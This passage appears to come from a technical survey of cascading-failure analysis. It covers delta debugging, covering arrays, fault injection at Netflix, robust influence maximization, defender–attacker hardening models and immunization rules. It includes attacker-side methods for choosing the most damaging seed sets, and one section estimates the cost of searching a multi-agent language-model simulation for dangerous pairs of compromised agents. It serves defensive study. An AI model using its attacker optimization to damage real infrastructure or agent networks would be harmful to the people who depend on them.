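Without monotonicity, a 1-minimal set can contain a smaller trigger set. Suppose a program rejects any input with an unmatched bracket, and otherwise crashes if the input contains the letters xy. The input (xy) makes it crash. Removing either letter prevents the crash, and so does removing either bracket, because the program then rejects the input. The four characters are therefore 1-minimal, although xy alone would cause the crash. Delta debugging tests the two halves, each character alone and each group of three, but never the middle two characters together. Power grids aren't always monotone either, so a 1-minimal set of outages can also contain a smaller trigger set.

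Delta debugging often removes most of the input. Zeller and Hildebrandt used it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser that followed 95 recorded user actions. After 82 runs, they had cut these to three: opening the print dialog, then pressing and releasing the mouse button on "Print". Another 57 runs reduced the web page being printed from 896 lines to one. A C program that crashed a compiler shrank from 755 characters to 77, but this took 733 runs.

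The search is much slower when many elements are needed. One program crashed on a million random characters, and the algorithm found a single character responsible in 24 runs. Another crashed only on a sequence of at least 2,121 characters. The algorithm cut the input to 2,122 characters after 494 runs, then needed more than 10,000 further runs to remove one more.

Shrinking can also replace the original failure with a different one. In Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, the smallest input for this second program grew from 2,121 to 6,749 characters when only crashes at the original place in the code counted. This problem matters to an analyst trying to explain a particular incident, but not to one who wants any trigger set.

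### Covering arrays

Delta debugging needs a failing set to start from, and covering arrays are a systematic way to look for one. A covering array for pairs is a list of runs in which every pair of components appears in all four combinations of working and failed. Four runs are enough for components A, B and C: one with no failures, one with A and B failed, one with A and C failed, and one with B and C failed.

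For 1,000 components, 14 runs are enough to test every pair in all four combinations of working and failed. Nothing fails in the first run. Each component fails in seven of the other 13, and no two components fail in the same set of seven. This is possible because there are 1,716 ways to choose seven runs from 13. Any two components fail together in at least one run, because seven plus seven is more than 13. Each also fails in some run where the other works, because their sets of seven differ.

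A covering array for triples is a set of runs that includes all eight combinations of failed and working states for every three components. For 1,000 components, 158 runs are enough. If each component fails independently with probability 1/2 in each run, the expected number of missing combinations is about 0.9. Because this is less than 1, some set of 158 runs must miss none.

Analysts can run all these simulations in parallel, because none depends on an earlier result. A simulation that ends in a cascade shows only that some combination of the failures it included is dangerous, but delta debugging can then shrink the set of failures.

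With these small arrays, about half of the components fail in most runs. The arrays work better for software options, where any mix of settings may be normal, than for breakdowns that do damage by themselves. A run limited to ten failures covers 45 pairs, so covering all 499,500 pairs takes at least 11,100 runs.

Testing only pairs or triples makes sense if most failures need few conditions. In the university lecture course *Programming Distributed Systems*, Bieniusa (2019) reports that most failures in distributed systems need no more than three input events, and that almost all can occur on three machines or fewer. But this describes only failures that someone has found, and those that need six events are harder to find. Engineers also build systems to survive small combinations of breakdowns. If four machines each hold a copy of the same file, no test of triples will make the file unavailable.

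### Working backwards from success

*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) introduced a method that uses knowledge of a system's back-ups to choose which failures to test. The method starts from a successful result and traces everything that contributed to it. A set of failures can prevent the result only if together they break every way of producing it.

Suppose a website can load a list of films from a cache, or rebuild it using a list service and a group service together. To prevent the list from loading, an attacker must disable the cache and at least one of the two services. The only minimal candidates are therefore the cache with the list service and the cache with the group service. There is no need to test disabling both services while the cache works, because the list would still load.

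The first version of the method worked only on programs written in a research language called Dedalus. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues adapted it to Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016). Netflix's traces showed which services had handled each request but not which back-ups existed, so the method had to find the back-ups by experiment.

They applied it to the request that loads the Netflix application and its first list of videos. After tracing a successful request, the method selected a cache to disable. The test caused no visible error, because other services rebuilt the list. Later tests disabled that cache only in combination with part of this back-up. Every test therefore either found a bug or reduced the number of combinations left to try.

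The method finished after just under 200 experiments, whereas testing every combination of faults for this request would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. It found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from watching videos, several of which required a combination of faults.

The method assumes that a route keeps working if none of its own parts fails, which can be wrong in an overload cascade. If a cache fails for every customer at once, the extra traffic may overload the back-up services, even though they look sufficient in a trace of one successful request. The Netflix experiments disabled services for only a small fraction of requests, to avoid disrupting other customers, so they would not have revealed such an overload.

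### When the outcome varies from run to run

If a cascade depends partly on chance, a single run can't show whether a set is dangerous. Suppose one set starts a cascade in 5% of runs and another in 10%. After 50 runs of each, an analyst would expect 2.5 cascades from the first and 5 from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The usual formula for the number of runs of each set is

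n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 runs of each set. Distinguishing 5% from 7.5% takes nearly 1,500, but 5% and 50% are so far apart that about 20 are enough.

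These repeats multiply the cost of the whole search. In a simulation of 1,000 language-model agents that each write ten messages, one run requires 10,000 messages. The following table shows the cost of looking for one dangerous pair of agents with 430 runs of each set:

| Method | Sets tested, at most | Runs | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | 499,500 | 215 million | 2.1 trillion |
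| Group testing, up to 100 agents at a time | 204 | 87,720 | 877 million |
| Group testing, any number at a time | 20 | 8,600 | 86 million |

Even with these totals, testing every pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 12,500 harmless pairs as unusually dangerous, and the analyst would have to test them again.

Group testing has fewer chances to go wrong, but one wrong result can send a binary search to the wrong components. Suppose every set that contains the dangerous pair starts a cascade in 10% of runs, and every other set in 5%. With 430 runs of each set, each result is correct about 98% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 results is wrong is roughly one in three. Reducing this risk to about 5% takes around 850 runs of each set. The search may need even more runs, because compromising hundreds of agents at once could itself make cascades more likely and hide the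 effect of the pair.

Analysts can save runs by looking only for combinations that almost always cause failure. Alvaro and colleagues tried each combination on several requests and counted a bug only if more than 75% of the requests failed. This rule filters out most random errors with few runs, but it would also miss a combination that causes a system-wide failure one time in ten.

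## When the spreading model is uncertain

Even a search that tests every set finds the best trigger set only for the model it uses. Suppose hubs h1 and h2 each point to ten nodes of their own, while a and b both point to the same eight nodes, and an attacker can choose two seeds. In the independent cascade model, with a probability of 0.5 on every link, the hubs activate an average of 12 nodes, counting the seeds, while a and b activate only 8 because they share their targets. If every node instead needs two active neighbours, the hubs activate no other nodes, while a and b activate all eight of their targets.

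| Seeds | Damage in the independent cascade model | Damage if nodes need two active neighbours | Worst-case share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 12 | 2 | 2/10 = 20% |
| h1 and a | 11 | 2 | 2/10 = 20% |
| a and b | 8 | 10 | 8/12 = 67% |

An attacker who doesn't know which model is right can choose the set with the best worst-case share. If σ(S) is the damage from seed set S in model σ, and S*_σ is the best set of the same size in that model, the attacker maximises

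ρ(S) = min over all σ of σ(S) / σ(S*_σ).

By this robust objective, a and b are the best pair.

A defender can't rely on the same calculation, because it misses h1 and h2, the most dangerous pair if the first model is right. A set that is harmless in one plausible model may be a trigger set in another, so the defender has to search each model separately.

A model can have the wrong probabilities, the wrong links or the wrong rule for when a node becomes active.

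### Wrong probabilities

Errors that vary randomly and independently from link to link don't affect the choice of seeds. *Robust Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2016) explains that an analyst can replace each uncertain probability with its average without changing the expected damage. A link whose probability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 behaves like one with a probability of 0.5.

Errors that many links share can greatly change how far failures spread. Suppose a network consists of two separate groups of 10,000 nodes, each with an average of ten randomly placed links per node, and the analyst knows only that every link's probability of passing on a failure lies between 0.08 and 0.12. A random seed activates about five nodes on average if the probability is 0.08, and about 1,000 if it is 0.12. Wherever the analyst places a single seed, the true probability may be 0.08 in that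 group and 0.12 in the other, so no choice guarantees even 1% of the average spread that the best seed would achieve.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in another paper called *Robust Influence Maximization*, studied this problem with a separate interval for each link's probability. They showed that in some networks of n nodes, the best possible worst-case share is only of order log n/√n, which approaches zero as the network grows. Finding a set with a worst-case share above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, as it is when the probabilities are known.

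One method runs greedy selection twice, once with every spreading probability at the bottom of its interval and once with every probability at the top. It keeps whichever set activates more nodes when the probabilities are at their lowest. Suppose that set activates 300 nodes at the lowest probabilities, and the greedy set for the highest probabilities activates 400 at those probabilities. The chosen set is then guaranteed to activate at least 0.75 × (1 − 1/e), or about 47%, as many nodes as the optimal set, wherever the true probabilities lie within their intervals.

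In tests by Chen and colleagues, the worst-case share fell rapidly as the intervals widened. They concluded that probabilities learned in earlier studies could give poor guarantees, because the intervals around them were fairly wide. Collecting more data narrowed the intervals and helped most when the researchers focused on links that cascades often cross.

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to allow more seeds. In the opening example, h1, a and b together activate 14 nodes on average in the first model and 11 in the second, which is more than the best pair in either. He and Kempe studied this trade-off for a list of M candidate models. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm limited to fewer than about k × ln M seeds can guarantee more than a vanishing fraction of the best worst-case share that k seeds can achieve. With

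k × (1 + ln M + ln(3/γ))

seeds, their algorithm guarantees 1 − 1/e of that share, minus γ. For five models and γ = 0.1, this is about six times as many seeds.

The algorithm sets a target, such as 60% of the optimum in every model. It then adds up the shares of the optimum that a seed set achieves across the models, counting any share above 60% as 60%. With five models, the total can reach 300% only if the set achieves at least 60% in each. The capped total is submodular, so greedy selection can look for a small set that reaches 300%. The algorithm raises or lowers the target depending on how many seeds this takes.

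Greedy selection can fail badly when applied directly to the worst-case share. In one of He and Kempe's examples, x1 activates 100 nodes in one model and none in the other, while x2 does the reverse. Two other nodes, u1 and u2, each activate one node in both models. Either x1 or x2 alone activates no nodes in one of the models, so greedy selection picks u1 and then u2. Its worst-case share was 3.8%, compared with 98.5% for the algorithm with the capped total.

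The methods differed much less on real data. He and Kempe built Twitter networks for five topics, including the Haiti earthquake and US politics, and networks of links between blogs and news sites for six different months. With 50% more seeds, every method did at least as well as if it had known the right topic or month. The same nodes were probably influential in most of the networks.

Extra seeds are far less useful when each link's probability has its own interval. In the worst case, every probability lies at one end of its interval, so 1,000 uncertain links give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, so the guarantee would require hundreds of times as many seeds. Chen and colleagues consider the approach useless in this case. The approach also requires every candidate model to be monotone and submodular, which rules out the opening example because one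 of its two models has fixed thresholds.

*Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) extends robust optimization to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions with a fixed inner opinion. The planner is uncertain about the inner opinions and changes how stubborn people are instead of choosing seeds. The method takes minutes on networks of a million nodes, but matching its best speed when the budget is limited or the errors are correlated remains an open problem.

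### Missing and false links

An analyst whose map omits a single link can miss much of a cascade. Suppose the nodes form a large square grid and a cascade moves one step in every direction per period. After 20 periods it has activated 841 nodes, in an area where the map contains about 1,600 links. If the map omits a link that carries the cascade to a distant part of the grid in period 6, another 421 nodes are active by period 20, and the analyst misses a third of the damage.

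In *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error*, Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024) proved that forecasts can be far too low even when the share of missing links approaches zero. Their result applies after a cascade has begun to spread but before it has covered the network. In their simulations, forecasts were 22% to 83% too low. When they studied travel between census tracts in the south-western United States, requiring at least six travellers for a link instead of five made the forecast 56% too low.

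Small errors in the location of a seed also matter. Chandrasekhar and colleagues moved one seed to a neighbouring node in a marketing network from rural India and compared the cascades before and after the move. Only 61% of the nodes activated in either cascade were activated in both. More surveys would not easily solve the problem of missing links, because estimating links this rare requires an unrealistically large sample.

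Underestimating the damage can make a trigger set look too weak to start a network-wide cascade. Suppose a cascade counts as network-wide when it takes down at least 40% of the network. If a forecast shows half the true damage, a set that takes down 60% appears to take down only 30%, which is below the cutoff.

Reconstructed banking networks, such as Grigat and Caccioli's, can also contain false links. In the earlier example with borrowers U, V, P and Q, an analyst who knows only each bank's total lending and borrowing might divide each lender's loans among the four borrowers in proportion to their debts. In the resulting network, if P and Q fail, each of the ten lenders they would really ruin loses only about 3.8, less than its equity of 5. No pair of failures ruins any lender in this network, so the minimum trigger set appears to have three members instead of two.

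*Measuring the value of accurate link prediction for network seeding* (2017) tested how errors in the recorded links affect the choice of seeds. The researchers removed true links at random, added about as many false ones, chose seeds on the altered network and ran the cascade on the original. In the model where a node becomes active once a fixed share of its neighbours are active, accurate links were essential when that threshold was low, but seeds chosen from an inaccurate network could still activate the whole network when it was high.

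But high thresholds also required many more seeds. On one network of 300 nodes, the researchers used 7 seeds for a threshold of 20% and 191 for a threshold of 80%. A single mistake may matter less among 191 seeds than among 7, so small trigger sets may be the most sensitive to errors in the map. When there were too few seeds for a full cascade, even small errors reduced the damage.

### Simple and complex contagion

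A simple contagion can spread through a single contact, while a complex contagion requires contact with several sources. Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that diseases and information spread as simple contagions, but that behaviours are typically complex. If a technology is useful only when others use it, people may wait for several friends to adopt it first. They may also disbelieve a story until they have heard it more than once.

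Whether a node needs one active neighbour or several affects which networks are vulnerable. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to the two nearest nodes on either side, two adjacent seeds activate the whole ring if every node needs two active neighbours. If the links connect random nodes instead, two seeds rarely share a neighbour, so the cascade usually stops immediately. A simple contagion, in which one active neighbour can be enough, tends to spread faster through random links because links within a cluster often lead to nodes that are already active.

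*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) found that this contrast depends heavily on treating adoption as certain. In its model, each exposure leads to adoption with probability p₁ until a person has met a set number of active neighbours, and with a higher probability p₂ from then on. If p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.8 and the set number is two, then one active neighbour gives a 20% chance of adoption and two give a combined chance of 84%. A fixed threshold is the extreme case in which p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1.

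Clusters provide reinforcement, but random links reach more people, and in most cases random networks spread the behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the conditions that most favoured clustering, clustered networks did better by 5% in only 22% of the range of probabilities. Their advantage shrank further when people had more neighbours or remained influential for longer.

Wan and colleagues compared networks, starting each cascade from a random person and some of that person's neighbours, but the same trade-off affects the choice of seeds. In the opening example, suppose a node's second active neighbour activates it with probability 0.8. If the first does so with probability 0.2, a and b activate 8.7 nodes on average and the hubs activate 6. The hubs activate more once the first neighbour's probability exceeds about 0.35. An analyst therefore needs to know how often one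 contact is enough, as well as whether a second contact helps.

### Learning from past cascades

An analyst who doesn't trust any model could try to learn the damage function from records of past cascades. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that even successful learning may not reveal a good seed set.

Their result concerns coverage functions, in which each seed reaches a fixed set of items and damage is the total weight of the items reached, as in the six-node example used to explain greedy selection. An analyst can learn such a function well enough to predict the damage from most sets like those in the records. An analyst who could look up the damage from any set could use greedy selection to achieve 63% of the optimum. But no algorithm that has only the records can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum for all coverage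 functions.

The proof assumes that the records are independent random samples, each consisting of a seed set and the damage it causes. It also assumes that the number of records grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, and that the analyst can't choose which sets to test. The limit comes from missing information, so unlimited computing time wouldn't remove it.

Balkanski and colleagues hide one good group of seeds among many bad groups of the same size. Members of a bad group reach many of the same nodes, while members of the good group do not. Small samples contain too few members of any group to reveal this difference. Large samples contain other nodes that together reach everything, so the analyst can't learn anything about the groups from the total damage. The analyst may learn which nodes belong together but can't tell which group is good.

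The proof rules out a guarantee that shrinks slowly as the network grows, and the formula for that guarantee contains an unspecified constant. The proof therefore doesn't show how much damage an analyst would miss on a particular network. Samples can also be enough when seeds overlap little. If other seeds never reduce a seed's gain by more than 20%, an algorithm can achieve about 64% of the optimum from suitable samples.

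The result doesn't apply to group testing or delta debugging, because the analyst chooses each test. It is more relevant to outage records, where the analyst can't choose which failures occurred. If each past event started with a random 10% of the nodes failing, only one in ten billion events would include all ten members of a particular trigger set.

### Random seeds instead of optimal ones

Mapping a network can cost more than adding seeds. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, cite an estimate of about $190,000 and more than eight months to survey the social networks of 120 Indian villages. They asked how many extra seeds a planner would need if they ignored the network and chose seeds at random.

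In one version of the independent cascade model, a cascade spreads through a large random network with an average of d links per node, and each link passes it on with probability c. If c × d is above 1, randomly chosen seeds with a few extra do as well as the best seeds in the large-network limit. The number of extra seeds has to grow with the network, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. This holds even if the best seeds are chosen by a planner who knows in advance which links will work. If c × d is 1 or less, even that planner reaches only a share of the network that shrinks toward zero as the network grows.

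If c × d is 1.5, for example, the working links join about 58% of the nodes into one large group. A random seed has a 58% chance of being in this group, so five random seeds have about a 1% chance of all missing it. Once one seed is in the group, better choices can add only small fragments outside it. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, seven random seeds reached about 95% as many nodes as the best five.

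Seeding hubs helps less than one might expect, because random seeds are likely to include some of a hub's many neighbours, which can then activate it. In a large star network where each link works with probability 0.5, six random seeds will almost certainly miss the centre, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of them activates it. On a Facebook network of nearly 4,000 people, where each link worked with probability 0.05, ten random seeds did better than 11 seeds chosen by a standard measure of centrality.

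In the version published in 2025, Akbarpour and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a broad range of random networks: either random seeding with a few extra seeds spreads further than the optimal set, or the optimal set itself spreads little. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) points out that the theoretical result is an average over random networks and covers only cascades that reach a sizeable share of the nodes. Where the result applies, keeping the network secret gives little protection, because an attacker without a map needs only a few more seeds.

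Fixed thresholds can remove this advantage, because random seeds rarely share a neighbour. In the earlier 1,000-node network, where the two hubs are the only dangerous pair, an attacker choosing at random would need about 700 seeds for an even chance of including both hubs. Akbarpour and colleagues suggest that random seeding might still work if enough nodes have a threshold of 1.

Choosing the best-connected nodes isn't a reliable substitute for an optimal search either. In *The Influence “Paradox”*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) simulated networks of 100 people who adopted a behaviour once 15% of their neighbours had done so. Seeding the ten best-connected people led to full adoption in a random network, but only slightly more than 50% adoption in a scale-free one.

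Hsiao and Christakis also reanalysed a randomized trial in Honduras that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for drinking water. In the nine villages where the trial introduced chlorine through the best-connected people, adoption was lower when links were concentrated on a few individuals. In the nine villages where it introduced vitamins this way, the trend was slightly the opposite, mainly because of one village. They attribute the contrast to a higher threshold for chlorine, which they inferred from its lower adoption. With so few villages, other differences between villages could also explain the pattern.

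## Hardening nodes against the worst trigger set

Hardening a node means protecting it so that it can't be a seed or can't pass a cascade on. A utility might fence a substation, and a supervisor might require a bank to hold more capital. In the defender–attacker problem, the defender hardens up to m nodes, and the attacker sees which ones and then picks the most damaging set of up to k others. If D is the hardened set, S the attacked set and f(S) the damage, the defender solves

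min over D of [max over S of f(S)], where |D| ≤ m, |S| ≤ k and S contains no node in D.

Suppose an attacker can hit two nodes, and only four pairs do serious damage: {1,2} does 100, {1,3} does 90, {2,3} does 85 and {4,5} does 80.

| Nodes hardened | Worst remaining pair | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | {1,2} | 100 |
| 1 | {2,3} | 85 |
| 1 and 2 | {4,5} | 80 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | None | 0 |

To stop every trigger pair, a defender must harden three nodes, two from nodes 1, 2 and 3 and one from nodes 4 and 5. Hardening them one at a time reduces the worst damage by 15, then 5, then 80, so a defender who stops once another node seems to add little would stop just before the largest reduction.

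The defender has to harden at least one node in every trigger set to stop them all. When all the minimal trigger sets are pairs, finding the fewest nodes to harden is the vertex cover problem, which is also the strictest version of network dismantling.

### Adding a response after the attack

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a three-level version in which the defender also responds after the attack. If R is the response and C(S, R) the resulting cost, the problem becomes

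min over D of [max over S of [min over R of C(S, R)]].

The two inner levels are the attacker–operator game used to search power grids, and the outer level chooses what to harden before that game begins.

Both versions can be solved by generating attacks one at a time. The analyst keeps a list of attacks, picks the best defence against those on the list, finds the worst attack on that defence, and adds it to the list. The real attacker has at least as many options as the list contains, so the best result against the list is a lower limit on the damage. The search ends when a tested defence keeps the damage down to this limit. With at most two hardened nodes, the example takes four rounds:

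| Defence tested | Worst attack on it | Damage | Lower limit with this attack on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {1,2} | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | {2,3} | 85 | 0 |
| 2 | {1,3} | 90 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | {4,5} | 80 | 80 |

If the search for attacks misses {4,5}, the last round finds nothing, and the defender wrongly believes that hardening nodes 1 and 2 is enough while remaining exposed to damage of 80. Brown and colleagues warn against basing defences on attacks found by rules of thumb, because a real attacker may find a more damaging one. Random Chemistry found only about 60% of the estimated minimal triples in the Polish grid, so a defence built on its results could leave many triples unblocked, although some of the missed triples would be blocked by chance because they share hardened components with the ones it found.

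*Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) takes another approach, working through the possible hardening plans and solving the attacker's problem for each. This works only if there are few enough plans. If hardening only prevents a node from being a seed, a better defence must harden at least one node in the worst remaining attack. With four-node attacks and eight nodes to harden, this leaves at most about 87,000 plans to examine, however large the network is. Finding the worst attack against each plan may still be hard.

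### Why the obvious defences fall short

Brown and colleagues tested the three-level model on a power grid with 48 buses and 69 lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could harden eight. Without any defence, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour in unserved demand. The best defence reduced this to $421,028, although it covered only two of the four lines in that attack. When the researchers forced the model to harden all four of those lines and choose the remaining four optimally, the cost was $538,192, or 28% more. Hardening one or two of the lines in an attack may be enough to make it ineffective, and the defender can then protect lines that other attacks need.

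A priority list can also mislead, because the best set of two nodes may not include the best single node. Suppose the trigger pairs are {A,B}, {A,C}, {B,D} and {C,E}, with damage of 100, 90, 80 and 70. A defender who can harden only one node should choose A, which reduces the worst remaining damage to 80. If the defender can harden two, choosing B and C stops every pair, while choosing A and B still leaves {C,E}, with damage of 70. A defender who hardens A this year and adds one node next year therefore can't reach the best set of two.

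Comparing even a few simple hardening plans can help. In a model of the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, Brown and colleagues found that destroying the two storage sites would stop all output. After they hardened a backbone of core components, an attacker had to destroy at least seven other components to reduce output by more than half.

### Vaccinate, attack, protect

In an epidemic or a computer virus outbreak, the defender can respond by protecting more nodes. Baggio, Carvalho and colleagues introduced the multilevel critical node problem in *Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem*. The defender first vaccinates some nodes. The attacker sees this and infects some of the others, and the defender then protects some that the attacker hasn't infected. The infection spreads along every link but can't enter a vaccinated or protected node. If s(D, I, P) is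 the number of nodes saved after vaccinating D, infecting I and protecting P, the problem is

max over D of [min over I of [max over P of s(D, I, P)]].

Suppose seven nodes form a chain, and the defender can vaccinate one node, the attacker can then infect one, and the defender can then protect one. If the defender vaccinates the middle node, two chains of three remain. The attacker infects the centre of one chain, the defender protects a node next to it, and the defender loses two nodes. The defender would lose three nodes with vaccination alone and four with protection alone.

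Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020) point out in *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* that vaccinating or protecting a node has the same effect on the rest of the network as removing it. If links work in both directions, all nodes count equally and no nodes can be protected after the attack, the attacker infects one node in each of the largest remaining components. The defender's task then resembles network dismantling, and choosing which nodes to vaccinate is still NP-complete.

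The full problem is harder than the problems in NP, under standard assumptions. For a problem in NP, a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, such as a small trigger set whose damage can be simulated. Here the question is whether there is a vaccination plan such that, for every attack, some protection saves at least K nodes. The plan alone isn't enough evidence, because someone checking it would still have to find a response to every attack.

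Questions with this pattern of "there is", "for every" and "there is" form the class Σ₃ᵖ, two levels above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Nabli and colleagues proved that the critical node problem is among the hardest in this class when nodes have different costs and values. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proves the same when all costs and values are equal. It also places a standard problem of defending an electric grid one level lower, in Σ₂ᵖ. In that problem, a computer can quickly calculate the operator's best response.

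Exact methods are slow even on small networks. Nabli and Carvalho (2020), in *Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems*, report that the fastest exact method then known took about 29 seconds on networks of 20 nodes and 14 minutes on networks of 100, with at most three nodes chosen per stage. Choosing three nodes per stage from 100 allows about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to play the game. *An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming* (2025) describes another exact method for problems that alternate between "there is" and "for every". The method refines a plan by adding each successful countermove to the problem.

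Nabli and Carvalho trained a neural network to play the game, starting with positions where only one move was left. It took less than nine seconds per graph, and its results were within about 5% of the optimum on graphs of up to 80 nodes. At 100 nodes the average gap was 49.6%, or 17.8% without one extreme case. A simpler method chooses the vaccinations as if no protection stage followed, then solves the last two stages exactly. Its average gap was at most 7.6% at every size, but it took about three and a half minutes at 100 nodes.

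These gaps can be measured only when an exact solution is available. On a larger network, an analyst has to estimate a vaccination plan's quality using approximate attacks and responses. If the simulated attack is much weaker than the worst possible one, the plan looks safer than it is.

### Cheaper rules for large networks

Simple rules are meant to make a network resistant to outbreaks in general, without searching for the worst attack. The best known is to immunize the hubs, the nodes with the most connections. *Epidemics on social networks* (2013) describes a comparison in which immunizing random nodes did not observably reduce infections, while immunizing hubs stopped the spread even at very low levels of immunization.

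Finding the hubs requires knowing how many links each node has. To avoid needing this information, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed picking people at random, asking each to name a random acquaintance, and immunizing the acquaintance. In a star with one centre and 100 outer nodes, a randomly chosen node is the centre about 1% of the time, while a random acquaintance of that node is the centre about 99% of the time.

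In larger networks, the advantage grows with the number of links. If an analyst makes 0.2N random picks in a network of N nodes, a node with k neighbours, each with j links, escapes immunization with probability e^(−0.2k/j). For j = 4, this probability is less than 1% for a hub with 100 neighbours and about 82% for a node with four.

For scale-free networks such as the Internet, Cohen and colleagues calculated that random immunization must cover almost every node to stop all outbreaks, while acquaintance immunization must cover about 25%. The threshold falls further if the analyst immunizes only nodes named at least twice. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) gives a similar range of 20% to 25% and notes that targeting the hubs directly takes fewer immunizations.

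A third rule is to lower the largest eigenvalue, λ, of the network's adjacency matrix, which records which nodes are linked. *Scalable Approximation Algorithm for Network Immunization* (2017) cites a proof that the epidemic threshold in an undirected network is 1/λ. An infection dies out if its infection rate divided by its recovery rate is below this threshold.

The eigenvalue rule doesn't always choose hubs. Suppose a network consists of a complete group of 11 nodes and a separate star with 50 outer nodes. The group's eigenvalue is 10 and the star's is about 7.1, so λ is 10. Immunizing the centre of the star, which has 50 links, leaves λ unchanged, but immunizing a member of the group, which has only ten, lowers λ to 9 and raises the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.11. The centre of the star becomes the best choice only after three members of the group are immune.

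Netshield, an approximate method for this rule, calculates the eigenvalue once and then adds nodes one at a time. According to *Network node immunization* (2026), one version takes on the order of m + nk operations to choose k of n nodes in a network with m links. For a million nodes, ten million links and 1,000 nodes to immunize, that is about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the original.

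A defender can also start a rival cascade, such as a correction to a false rumour. Suppose 20 people stand in a chain, the rumour starts with person 1, each version spreads one person per step, and everyone keeps the first version they hear. Making person 10 immune leaves nine people believing the rumour. If person 10 also spreads a correction from the start, only five believe the rumour. If the correction starts four steps late, seven do.

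These rules suit cascades that can spread through a single contact. They can fail when the damage depends on a combination of failures, as with borrowers P and Q, who were dangerous only together.

### Hidden and randomized protection

The defender–attacker problem assumes that the attacker sees the defences. Brown and colleagues consider this prudent, because an attacker who knows less can't do more damage than the model predicts. But the assumption can lead defenders to overlook the value of secrecy. In their model of border patrols near Yuma, Arizona, the best visible combination of checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter detected an infiltrator with probability 0.11. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised the probability to 0.6, though infiltrators would eventually learn about them.

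A defender who faces repeated attacks can randomize instead. Games in which a defender spreads limited protection over many targets are known as security games. In the example with five nodes, a defender who can harden two could choose among these plans in secret:

| Nodes hardened | Pair left open | Damage if attacked | Probability of choosing this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {4,5} | 80 | 28% |
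| 1 and 4 | {2,3} | 85 | 26% |
| 2 and 4 | {1,3} | 90 | 24% |
| 3 and 4 | {1,2} | 100 | 22% |

The defender leaves the more damaging pairs open less often, so attacking any pair does about 22 in expected damage, compared with 80 against the best visible defence. This holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as they can't see which plan is in use. No other way of randomizing does better, since any two hardened nodes leave at least one pair open.

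Randomizing lowers the defender's average loss but raises the largest possible loss, because an attack on {1,2} now has a 22% chance of causing damage of 100. It suits patrols or software checks better than walls and transformers, which are slow to move and easy to observe.

### Unknown and changing networks

Targeted defences become more effective as the defender learns more about the network, but *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) calls them hardly feasible when the structure is only partly known. Defenders can instead use acquaintance immunization or infer the links from past infections. *Learn to Vaccinate* (2025) tested the second approach on real-world networks by watching an infection spread, estimating the links and then choosing whom to vaccinate. This did better than random vaccination after only 100 rounds of observation and stopped improving at around 800. A defender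 who can't let an infection run while collecting data would need records from earlier outbreaks.

Most of these models also assume that protecting some nodes doesn't change how the others connect. Suppose each person has 10 contacts and infects each susceptible one with probability 0.15, so one case causes an average of 1.5 others. Immunizing a random 40% of people reduces this to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If people then feel safe and increase their contacts to 12, the average rises to 1.08 and the infection can spread again. Hardening a power line could have a similar effect if operators responded by running more power through it. An analyst can test for this by recalculating the worst attack with the likely changes included.

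### The cost of planning for the worst case

Critics can object that planning for the worst case wastes money on attacks that will probably never happen. Suppose one trigger set would cause 100 units of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, while another would cause 20 units and has a 1 in 50 chance. Hardening one node would stop either set, but not both. A worst-case planner would stop the first, preventing an average of 0.01 units of damage a year. Stopping the second would prevent 0.4 units, or 40 times as much.

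This objection is strong for storms and equipment faults, which don't depend on what the defender protects. A deliberate attacker can switch to another target, so probabilities estimated before the defence may be wrong afterwards. Brown and colleagues argue that civilian planners facing terrorists should prepare for what is possible, because they have little experience judging which attacks are likely.

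Their approach still requires some judgement about likelihood, because the analyst has to decide how many nodes an attacker can hit at once. Brown and colleagues doubt that terrorists could strike more than ten substations in a region at once, and treat ten as a cautious limit. In the five-node example, the defender doesn't need to harden any nodes against an attacker who can hit only one, because the attack does no serious damage, but must harden three against an attacker who can hit two. They recommend solving the model for several levels of attack to show what each additional level of protection would cost.

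## Whether cascade models describe language-model agents

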